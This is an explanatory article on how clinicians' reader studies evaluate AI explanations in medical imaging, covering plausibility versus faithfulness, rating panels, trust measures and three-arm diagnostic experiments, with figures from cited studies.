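# How clinicians' reader studies test AI explanations, and where those studies fall short

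## What clinicians judge in a reader study of AI explanations

A reader study is an experiment in which several clinicians, the readers, judge the same or comparable medical cases under set conditions. Developers and hospitals use such studies to find out whether AI software helps the people who interpret scans. Many AI systems now also show an explanation, a display meant to account for the system's answer, and researchers have begun to test these explanations with readers too. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, 23 of them from 2025.

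Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray. The AI system's answer for the case, called the AI advice, appears beside the image and reads "pneumonia, 85%". A heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the regions that supposedly influenced the advice, covers the lower part of one lung. An experimenter could ask the radiologist several questions. Is the heatmap clear? Does it mark the right place? Do you trust the system? What is your diagnosis, and was it the same before you saw the AI advice?

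A clinician's answers may not agree with each other. The radiologist may understand immediately that the red patch means "look here" but think it is in the wrong place. Or the radiologist may agree with the location but think the 85% confidence is far too high. Clinicians may also tell an experimenter that they don't trust the system, then change their diagnosis to match it.

Ud Din and colleagues sorted what the 51 studies had measured into six kinds of outcome: understanding, trust, diagnostic decisions, usefulness in practice, preference among explanations, and safety. They defined safety as whether an explanation keeps clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Understanding was covered in 41 studies, and trust and diagnostic decisions in 36 each. Only 11 studies covered safety, and six of those had a measurement designed for it.

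Clinicians' ratings of an AI explanation can depend on the question they are asked. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 participants, mostly physicians with some medical students, chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and eight kinds of explanation. Participants rated each on a five-point scale. A heatmap scored higher than no explanation on whether the display gave enough information to understand the diagnosis (2.03 versus 1.85), but lower on whether the display was understandable (2.73 versus 3.24). A box around the suspicious area together with a written report scored highest on every scale. When participants made diagnoses with that combination, however, 32% of the diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Wagner and Schlippe had made half of the AI diagnoses wrong on purpose, so these error rates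 do not carry over to ordinary use, but the ratings did not indicate how often participants would be wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

Heatmaps are the most common explanation in these studies. The usual way to make one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works backwards from the model's score for a diagnosis such as "pneumonia". It estimates how strongly that score responds to each part of a late layer of the neural network, which still keeps the rough layout of the image, and colours the parts that matter most. Other methods cover up patches of the image one at a time and record how the score changes. A heatmap shows a location but doesn't identify the finding there. A red patch at the base of the lung fits infection, fluid or a collapsed lobe equally well, so the radiologist has to supply the reason.

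Some systems instead show similar images from earlier patients, or prototypes, which are typical image parts that the network has learned for each diagnosis. A prototype model computes its scores from the new image's similarity to these prototypes, and the reader sees which part of the image matched which prototype.

A counterfactual image shows what would have to be different for the model's advice to change. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026), a guide for radiologists, gives the example of a mammogram that a model rates as high risk, next to an altered version with a smaller, smoother lesion that the model would rate as low risk. Concept-based explanations use the vocabulary of the radiology report to estimate how far a named feature, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule, pushes the model towards its answer. A rationale is a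 written explanation, now usually generated by a large language model, that can read just like a colleague's note.

Researchers have studied some of these kinds of explanation far more than others. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 used heatmaps or other methods that assign importance to parts of the input, 11 used examples and six used concepts. Most of what researchers know about clinicians and AI explanations therefore comes from studies of heatmaps and similar methods.

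### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. Its plausibility is how far it agrees with what a clinician finds reasonable, and its faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model actually used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers on language software often failed to separate the two, and medical imaging researchers have since adopted the distinction. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), illustrates plausibility with a heatmap for pneumonia, which is plausible if it marks the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease.

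A faithful explanation may look absurd. Durak and colleagues note that some models learned to recognise a pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap for such a model would highlight the drain, which would look wrong to any radiologist even though it accurately showed how a bad model worked.

An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Pneumonia models have learned to rely on signs that the image came from a portable X-ray machine. Suppose the model behind "pneumonia, 85%" does this, but its heatmap highlights the cloudy patch in the lung because the heatmap method favours conspicuous areas. The radiologist sees the patch, agrees with the heatmap and feels reassured. Durak and colleagues regard this failure as the more troubling one because the screen would look the same if the model had used the patch.

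Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible from the image, the explanation and their training. They can't judge from these whether it is faithful, because that depends on how the model computed its advice, which the screen doesn't show. To check faithfulness, someone has to intervene on the model or its input, for instance by covering the red region and seeing whether the advice changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true of it would not need the explanation.

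If readers diagnose better with an explanation than without it, the explanation is useful, but it may not be faithful. A faithful explanation accurately shows why the model answered as it did. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of the difference that carries over easily to X-rays. Suppose a system draws its heatmap at random places inside the lungs when its advice is right, and at random places in the black border of the image when its advice is wrong. Readers would soon learn to trust the advice only when the heatmap falls inside the lungs, and their diagnoses would improve. But none of the heatmaps would show why the model gave its answer.

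Many people hope that radiologists who see a heatmap highlight a chest drain will realise that the model has learned a shortcut and discount its advice. That inference is sound only if the heatmap is faithful, so somebody has to establish its faithfulness beforehand, which developers seldom do. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed prototype models for medical images and examined 101 papers closely. Of these, 26 offered explanations in terms of image parts or cases, and four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

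Written rationales have the same weakness but are more persuasive. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports experiments that tested whether the terms in language models' rationales for clinical decisions had affected the models' answers. Of the symptoms the models cited, 19.2% had, as had 31.8% of the anatomical terms, the highest share of any reported category. In one case, a rationale listed heart anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder), an underactive parathyroid and unusual physical features present from birth. Only the last had not affected the answer. A physician would find all four sensible, since they belong to the same clinical picture, and could not tell from the text which one the model had not used.

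Lago and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation method gives similar results for similar images, then whether it is plausible, then whether it is faithful, and only then studying its usefulness with clinicians. This order saves clinicians' time, but a method that truthfully exposes a model's reliance on chest drains could fail the plausibility test. For finding faults in a model, testing faithfulness first seems better.

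### What "meaningful" and "trustworthy" mean

Study reports often say that clinicians found an explanation meaningful, and the word covers several things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has given it a fairly narrow sense. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the agency's principles:

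- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

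Phillips and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation is meaningful to its audience from whether it accurately reflects how the model works. A heatmap that highlights the lung is meaningful but inaccurate if the model relied on something else, while a full printout of the network's internal weights is accurate but meaningless. They note that the two properties often conflict, because the detail that makes an explanation accurate can make it too hard for its audience to understand. They also distinguish both from decision accuracy, which is whether the advice itself is correct. "Pneumonia" may be the right answer with a misleading heatmap, or the wrong answer with a heatmap that shows exactly how the model made the error.

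Most clinicians would want more from an explanation than to understand it. A radiologist may understand that a heatmap points to the left lung but find this no help in deciding whether the shadow there is pneumonia or a tumour. Lago and colleagues treat clinical relevance, which this heatmap lacks, as part of usefulness, and hold that assessing it requires a study with medical professionals. When a paper reports that an explanation was "clinically meaningful", it is worth checking whether the study's readers said they understood it, agreed with it or could use it.

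"Trustworthy" causes a similar confusion. The NIST document treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system, and explainability as one contributor to it alongside accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, privacy, fairness and others. Trust is an attitude of the clinician, who can trust a system that does not deserve it. Surveys record this attitude. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) found that 42 of 46 participants considered explainability a necessary condition for trusting such models. Most also said they would look for more information before deciding if a model contradicted their diagnosis, and 26 would turn to the model's explanation. Wanting an explanation is reasonable, but these radiologists would rely on it when most is at stake, and they cannot tell by looking whether it is faithful to the model.

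Safe use requires readers to have high trust in good advice and low trust in bad advice. A questionnaire cannot establish whether they do. Researchers need an experiment with known answers so they can see what readers do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

### How an ordinary reader study works

The standard design predates interest in explanations. Experimenters collect cases and set a reference standard, the answer they will treat as correct for each case, based on a biopsy, later follow-up of the patient or a panel of experts. Readers then judge the cases without the AI system (unaided) and with it (aided), and the experimenters score both sets of answers against the reference standard. Using many readers and cases guards against a result that depends on one gifted radiologist or a few easy scans.

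The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, describes two ways to arrange the readings. In a sequential design, the reader gives an unaided answer and sees the software's output immediately afterwards. In a crossover design, the reader does the unaided and aided readings in separate sessions, with a gap between them, called a washout, to forget the cases. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks and asks manufacturers who choose a different one to justify it with data.

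*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a reader study. It tested qER, Qure.ai's software for detecting bleeding, signs of stroke, skull fractures and other urgent findings on head CT scans. The 30 readers, from four UK National Health Service trusts, were 15 emergency clinicians, 10 general radiologists and 5 radiographers. They read 150 scans of emergency patients. Two neuroradiologists independently examined every scan, and a third settled their disagreements. By this reference standard, 98 scans were abnormal and 52 were normal. Each reader read all 150 scans unaided, waited two weeks, and then read them again in a new random order with the software's output, for a total of 9,000 readings.

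With the software, sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans that readers caught) rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while specificity (the share of normal scans that they passed as normal) fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The average reader caught about seven more of the 98 abnormal scans and raised about three more false alarms among the 52 normal ones. The study's main measure, the area under the curve, did not change significantly. It summarises how well readers separate abnormal from normal scans across all thresholds. Novak and colleagues conclude that readers became more willing to call a scan abnormal but no better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones.

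Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common abnormal scans are. Experimenters usually include a higher share of diseased cases than clinicians see in practice, since otherwise they would need a very large number of scans. Here, about two thirds of the scans were abnormal. If only one scan in ten were abnormal in some emergency department, and the percentages stayed the same, the software would help readers catch about seven more abnormal scans per 1,000 but would also lead to about 50 more false alarms.

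There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. The washout period was half as long as the FDA recommends. All readers did the unaided session first, so practice may account for part of any improvement, including the drop in reading time from 192 to 173 seconds per scan. Qure.ai, which employs some of the authors, funded the work through a National Health Service award.

The main limit of Novak and colleagues' study, as a test of explanations, is that readers had either all of the software's output or none of it. The software listed the abnormalities it had found, then showed the relevant slices of the scan with an overlay marking the abnormal areas. Novak and colleagues suggest that readers may have used the overlay as an alert to look again at areas they might have missed. That sounds right, but a reader who had seen only the list might have looked again too. To find out what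 an explanation adds, experimenters also need a condition in which readers receive the AI's advice without the explanation.

Reader studies of explanations also face a difficulty that the head CT study did not. Neuroradiologists can settle whether a scan shows bleeding, but it is much less clear who could settle which explanation of the software's answer is correct. Experts can mark the region they would have pointed to, which gives a standard for whether an explanation is plausible. Judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with how the model reached its answer.

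Researchers have varied the basic design in several ways. The simplest studies drop the diagnosis and have a panel of clinicians score explanations on rating scales. Others keep the diagnosis and compare readers who see only the AI's advice with readers who also see an explanation, or they include some wrong advice and count how often readers follow it. Some vary whether readers commit to a judgement before or after they see the AI output, because information seen first tends to pull later judgements towards it (anchoring). Comparing heatmaps with expert-marked regions requires clinicians only to mark the regions, and testing faithfulness requires no clinicians. A few teams have tracked readers' eye movements or used the software and its explanations in working clinics.

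## Panels of clinicians who rate explanations

The easiest way to test an explanation is to show it to clinicians and ask what they think of it. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 21 did only this. In eight, one to three specialists looked over the explanations, and in the other 13 a panel filled in a questionnaire. None of the 21 measured whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis. Many of the other studies combined a questionnaire with a diagnostic task, so ratings are the most common evidence about clinicians and AI explanations.

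In a rating study, researchers run an AI system on selected cases. For each case, clinicians see the image or patient data, the AI's advice and one or more explanations. They then rate how much they agree with a series of statements, often on a Likert scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers compare the average ratings across explanations or report what share of the panel agreed.

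*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) is a typical small example. Fourteen health professionals, all with less than five years of clinical experience, looked at three cases from an AI system that assesses pregnancy risk in Bangladesh. They chose the explanation they preferred for each case and answered questions about clarity and trust. They preferred a "hybrid" explanation in 30 of the 42 responses, but this is weaker evidence than 42 independent responses would be, because each person gave three.

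The choice of cases can determine the result of a rating study. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports on an AI system's classification of heartbeats. A language model had written the reports from SHAP scores, which estimate how far each part of the input pushed the classifier's output up or down. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The heartbeats were representative normal and abnormal ones, which illustrate the system well but are a poor test of whether doctors will notice its mistakes. The cardiologists also had no version without the report for comparison, so they had to imagine how much they would otherwise have trusted the prediction.

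### What the questionnaires ask

Some researchers write their own statements, and others borrow them from published scales. *EviGen* (2026), a paper on generating written rationales for clinical predictions, borrowed from several scales, and the sample statements below come from its questionnaire. "[System]" stands for the name of the AI system. Technology acceptance items come from research on why people adopt new software.

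| Instrument | What it covers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| System Causability Scale | Whether the user could follow the explanation and put it to use | "I did not need support to understand the explanations." |
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Whether the explanation tells the user enough about the system | "[System]'s explanation shows me how accurate [System] is." |
| Trust scales, including Trust in Automation questionnaires | Whether the user finds the system reliable | "I am wary of [System]." |
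| Technology acceptance items | Whether the user finds the system useful and easy to use, and intends to use it | (varies) |

Agreeing with the statement "I am wary of [System]" counts against the system, so researchers reverse the scores for that statement before averaging. The averages can look more precise than they are. In *EviGen*, seven clinical reviewers rated whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work. Its rationales averaged 4.43 out of 5, and a free-form rationale averaged 4.14. With seven raters, that gap is two points in total, so one reviewer could have closed it by rating the free-form rationale two points higher.

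Papers often describe such scales as validated, meaning that someone has checked whether the statements measure what they are supposed to measure. That check applies to the kind of people who took part in it. The largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review used both the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a Trust in Automation questionnaire, and was the only one that randomly assigned people to groups and calculated beforehand how many it needed. But its 118 participants were not medical experts, so its results provide little evidence of how the scales work with clinicians. Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, reported that no validated questionnaire on explanation methods existed, and wrote their own, which two radiologists checked for clarity.

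Whether the raters are lay people or clinicians probably matters. A lay person can rate a heatmap only by its appearance, but a radiologist who rates it as convincing may mean that the red patch lies on the tumour.

Clinicians are well placed to judge some of the statements they rate, such as whether a display was clear or the advice fits clinical practice. Other statements require knowledge they don't have. A doctor can't tell from an explanation how accurate a system is without also knowing how often it is right. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a paper on an AI model for reading CT scans, asked radiologists whether they agreed that "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions." A radiologist who hadn't noticed the AI misleading them would sincerely agree.

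One remedy is to ask a question with a right answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of written and visual explanations for clinical decisions, asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy as a percentage, alongside the usual statements such as "I trusted this AI". Researchers can compare the estimate with the AI's actual accuracy to see whether a participant overestimated or underestimated it, which they can't do with a trust rating of 4 out of 5.

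The variety of measures makes studies hard to compare. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, analysed 82 user studies to sort out the properties that researchers measure. They note that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers define these in several ways and have not agreed on a common framework. Two papers reporting higher "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

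Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last stage of screening, 84 contained no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 19 left out study details that the reviewers needed.

### What the ratings add up to

Ud Din and colleagues counted the results in each direction for each outcome, using only studies with a measurement designed for that outcome. The table below gives their counts, ordered by the share of positive results.

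| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference among explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations did best when researchers asked clinicians for their opinion. Results were positive 91% of the time when researchers asked whether clinicians found explanations useful, but a third of the time when they tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. The second figure comes from only six studies, too few to rely on heavily, but the drop is large and concerns the outcome that matters most for patients.

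"Positive" means something different for each outcome. For trust, it means that clinicians trusted the AI more, which is good only if the AI deserved that trust. For preference, it means that the panel clearly favoured one explanation over others, which could happen even if all of them were bad. For diagnostic decisions, some studies compared readers who had the explanation with readers who had no AI, so the improvement may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. The counts also leave out the size of each effect, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the studies at high risk of bias.

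These studies all reported that clinicians found explanations useful, which has been taken as a sign that clinicians consistently value them. That may be right, but developers often test their own displays, and clinicians can say that a display could be useful without committing to use it. Mixed results, with only half of the studies reporting that clinicians found explanations useful, would be easier to believe.

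### The prostate MRI studies

Counting results as positive or negative also depends on how reviewers read each paper, as Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge. They count Gulum and colleagues' study as negative for both understanding and trust, and report that its radiologists rated all the explanation methods poorly. The study's title suggests this, but its numbers are more favourable.

Gulum and colleagues asked ten radiologists, with 12 years of experience on average, to look at 25 prostate MRI images each and say whether a lesion was present. Five images came without an explanation. The other 20 came with heatmaps from five methods, four images per method. The radiologists also rated from 1 to 5 how well each method showed why the model had made its decision. Gulum and colleagues tested four more methods that also display how uncertain the heatmap is. Average ratings ran from 2.0 for SHAP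 to 3.8 for BayLIME, one of the methods that display uncertainty. Seven of the nine methods scored above the midpoint of the scale. For the four uncertainty methods, they also published average ratings of understanding and confidence, which were all above the midpoint.

In this study, the radiologists' ratings only partly matched how much each method helped them. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image, had the highest rating of the five ordinary methods and brought the largest gain in accuracy. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps from many slightly noisy copies of an image, had the second-lowest rating and made detection worse. But SHAP improved detection despite having by far the lowest rating.

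The radiologists had read only 40 images with each of the ordinary methods, so chance may explain some of this. In support of the ratings, Trombley, Gulum and colleagues concluded in an earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection*, that the perceived quality of explanations was related to their actual quality. In the 2024 study, BayLIME likewise ranked first among the uncertainty methods for both lesion detection and perceived quality. Both papers are self-described pilot studies, and together they suggest that ratings loosely follow usefulness.

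According to their comments, the radiologists gave higher marks to heatmaps that marked the lesion precisely and lower marks to noisy ones. They wanted an explanation to resemble how they would justify a diagnosis themselves. Gulum and colleagues had withheld the model's classification during the detection task to avoid biasing the readers, so the radiologists were rating how well a heatmap explained a decision they had not seen. They could still judge whether the heatmap had found the lesion, and they seem to have done so.

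This fits how radiologists describe their own work. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 44 of 46 participants said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features. An explanation that does the same will look good to them, even if the model reached its output in a different way.

The type of explanation may matter too. Ud Din and colleagues describe another prostate MRI study, in which seven readers used explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of scores on the standard scale for prostate lesions. But the studies differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

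### Trust

Trust is the outcome that developers most often hope to raise. A 2024 review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change significantly in three, and rose or fell in two, depending on the form of the explanation.

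The ten studies measured trust through interviews and on scales of five, six, seven or ten points. One used radiologists' confidence in their answers as a proxy for trust, and another relied on two physicians.

The five positive studies among the ten are weaker evidence than they appear. One asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether they intended to use AI with and without explanations, so it measured their response to explanations in general, not to a particular one. In another, 70% of the pathology professionals who answered agreed that explanations had increased their trust. A third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. In the largest experiment in the review, 223 physicians read X-rays, some with annotations marking the finding, and the annotations made little or no difference to trust. On this evidence, clinicians like the idea of explanations, but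 it is uncertain whether a particular explanation increases their trust in a particular system.

Interviews in one of the ten studies suggest a reason. Physicians and pharmacists who worked with an AI tool for cancer prescriptions often skipped the explanations because reading them took time or seemed redundant, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians can still give a rating of 4 to an explanation they skipped.

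Clinicians' trust also depends on things that explanations don't provide. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, surveyed 41 healthcare professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. Explanations can still add to trust without being what matters most. When the 46 radiologists and trainees mentioned above were asked why they wanted a model to be explainable, most chose having confidence and trust in using it. Each survey alone would give a developer a very different impression of what clinicians want.

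Ratings of explainability and trust can also diverge within the same questionnaire. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* gave each of 68 clinicians one of three written scenarios about an AI tool. They rated the tool in a triage scenario 3.92 out of 5 for explainability and the tools in the other two scenarios 4.47 and 4.54, but their trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between scenarios. The study was too small to detect any but fairly large differences, so explainability may still have affected trust.

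### When clinicians overrate their own understanding

People's ratings of how well they understand an explanation are a poor measure of whether they do. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method that removes one piece of the input at a time. In two studies, participants rated the occlusion explanations as significantly easier to understand, but there was no evidence that occlusion made them better at recognising the right definition of what an explanation showed. The odds of a correct answer with occlusion were 1.14 times those with SHAP in one study and 1.27 times in the other, and both estimates were compatible with no difference.

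Clinicians seem to have the same difficulty. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists about AI analyses of retinal scans, which hospitals could use to look for eye damage from cancer drugs. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians' understanding varied considerably across the six kinds of AI output, and that the clinicians often overestimated it. They conclude that clinicians' ratings alone can't establish whether explanations have a clinical benefit. This seems right, because clinicians who misunderstand an output but feel sure of it won't ask for help or ignore it, as they could if they knew it confused them.

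*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, a system that lets doctors inspect which factors led to a prediction, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. They rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 on average. They were significantly more confident in their decisions when they used the system, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. In interviews, they described checking the system's reasoning against what they knew of the disease. This is sensible, but there is no sign in the accuracy results that it caught many errors.

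Wagner and Schlippe collected ratings and diagnoses from the same people. Of their 33 participants, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The highest-rated display, the box with a written report, averaged 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.88 for being usable in practice. Yet half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the displays.

Participants also had little chance to judge whether the explanations were true. Wagner and Schlippe assembled their displays from public X-ray collections and the output of published methods, and they knew of no existing system for one of the combinations. The participants were therefore rating formats. Wagner and Schlippe suggest that the written report was rated highly for completeness because radiologists already use reports. If so, high ratings partly reflect familiarity, and any AI system could raise its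 rating by copying the layout of a hospital report.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are quick to collect, and developers can gather them before they have a system fit for a diagnostic experiment. Such an experiment takes many hours of clinicians' time, which would be wasted if nobody could read the display.

*Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* tested heatmap methods for retinal scans in two stages. First, an ophthalmologist and an AI specialist independently reviewed 100 heatmaps from each method and narrowed the methods to three. Then 21 specialists rated how well the regions highlighted by each remaining method agreed with the model's diagnosis, and their ratings put the three in a clear order. The paper correctly presents these ratings as a measure of clinical plausibility, not as evidence of how the model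 reaches its diagnosis.

Clinicians also notice faults that developers miss. The radiologists in Gulum and colleagues' study pointed out that the heatmaps often marked prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of the lesion, an error that an engineer might have mistaken for a correct result. Manz, Baecker and colleagues (2025) had pathologists evaluate heatmaps for grading prostate cancer under the microscope. In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?*, they report that the pathologists preferred the Grad-CAM++ method and that the evaluation exposed limitations in some of the others.

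Low ratings sometimes match poor performance too. In Wagner and Schlippe's study, the plain heatmap was rated the least understandable of the single displays and led to the most false diagnoses, so a panel would have been right to reject it based on the questionnaire alone.

So the defence of rating panels holds for finding bad displays but not for approving good ones, because a display can score well on every question about clarity and still lead readers into errors, as the box and report did. Rejecting displays because of low ratings also carries some risk. Developers who dropped every method with a low rating would have dropped SHAP from the prostate study, where it seemed to help. They would also tend to drop faithful explanations of a bad model, such as a heatmap that marks a chest drain.

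### What a high rating is evidence of

How much a high rating proves depends on the question. If clinicians say that a display is clear, that is fairly good evidence that it will not confuse similar clinicians, though a short comprehension test would be better. If they say that a heatmap marks the right place, that is good evidence that it is plausible, because they know where the disease is. If they say that an explanation would be useful, they are predicting their own behaviour and may be wrong. If they say that they understand how the system reached its answer, that is evidence only that they feel they understand it.

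Le and colleagues make a similar division for prototype explanations, which they recommend evaluating at five levels. One level tests whether experts find a prototype clinically meaningful. Separate levels test whether the prototype drives the prediction and whether clinicians make better decisions with it, and a prototype that passes one test may not pass another.

Ratings of trust are the hardest to interpret, but including cases where the AI is wrong can make them more informative. Wysocki and colleagues did this with their retinal scans. When the AI output matched expert opinion, explanations increased clinicians' trust. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, trust fell among experienced clinicians, as it should have, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed answers. With only correct outputs, the study would have shown that explanations increase trust but missed that less experienced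 clinicians could not reliably tell when to withhold it.

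## Experiments that compare decisions with and without explanations

Ratings cannot show whether an explanation improves diagnoses, so researchers also ask clinicians to make diagnoses and score those diagnoses. The usual experiment compares clinicians who use an AI system to clinicians who don't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies, 88 of them on diagnostic tasks, and 67 of those 88 made this comparison.

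Comparing clinicians' unaided decisions with those they make using both a prediction and its explanation is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system but, like the head CT study, it cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed 10 patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. Because the physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, the predictions alone might have helped just as much. The evaluation in *NV-Reason-CT* has the same limitation, since its two radiologists read ten CT scans unaided and then reviewed them with the model's full reasoning and a draft report.

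To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's advice, an experiment needs three arms: no AI, AI advice alone, and AI advice with an explanation. If readers are right in 70% of cases unaided, 80% with the advice and 81% with the explanation added, an experimenter with only the first and last arms would report that explainable AI raised accuracy by 11 points, though ten of those points came from the advice. Some experimenters instead leave out the unaided arm, so they can measure what the explanation adds to the advice but not whether the AI helps at all.

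Experimenters can use a sequential design for the three arms, where each reader answers a case three times in a row and sees more of the AI's output each time. They can also use a crossover design, as in a mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, or assign a different group of readers to each arm.

Readers who answer three times in a row see the image again each time, so they may correct a mistake for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They may also be reluctant to change their first answer. Assigning readers to separate groups avoids both problems, but one group may happen to contain better readers.

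### What the experiments measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that a reader gets right. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In the brain tumour study described below, 18 of the 25 scans showed the most aggressive type of tumour, so a reader who gave that answer every time would have scored 72%. That reader's sensitivity would be 100%, because they would catch every tumour of that type, but their specificity would be 0%, because they would misjudge all the others. Some researchers report the average of sensitivity and specificity, called balanced accuracy.

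Readers usually rate their own confidence. A rise in confidence is welcome only if accuracy rises too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas. They were significantly more confident with an AI system that gave explanations than with a conventional one. Their accuracy was also slightly higher, but not significantly.

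Reading time matters because an explanation could be useful if it made readers faster without making their readings worse, but the explanation itself takes time to read. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists wrote reports with either a list of the abnormalities the model predicted or the model's full reasoning. With the list alone, they still had to go back to the image to find and describe each abnormality. They saved substantial time with the reasoning, but it came with a draft report they could paste and edit, which probably accounts for much of the saving.

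Decision switching is the share of first answers that readers change after they see the AI's output. Experimenters can measure it only if readers commit to an answer beforehand. It captures changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. If readers correct ten mistakes and make ten new ones, their accuracy is the same as if they had ignored the AI. The direction of each change therefore matters as much as the number of changes.

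### Neurosurgeons and a heatmap

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, ran a three-arm comparison with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training. The neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from 25 MRI scans. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The AI model graded 22 of the 25 correctly.

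For each scan, the neurosurgeons gave their own grade, answered again after seeing the model's grade, and gave a final answer after seeing a heatmap. Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods and chose SmoothGrad because it reflected the model's decision process most truthfully, so a poor heatmap method is less likely to explain the result than in most studies.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Answers changed at this step | Changed to the right grade | Changed to the wrong grade |
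|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% | – | – | – |
| AI advice | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 36 | 8 |
| AI advice and heatmap | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 9 | 4 |

The advice produced a statistically significant gain of 5.2 points (p = 0.002), and the heatmap added 0.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35). Without the advice-only arm, Jin and colleagues would have found a six-point gain and could not have known how little of it came from the heatmap.

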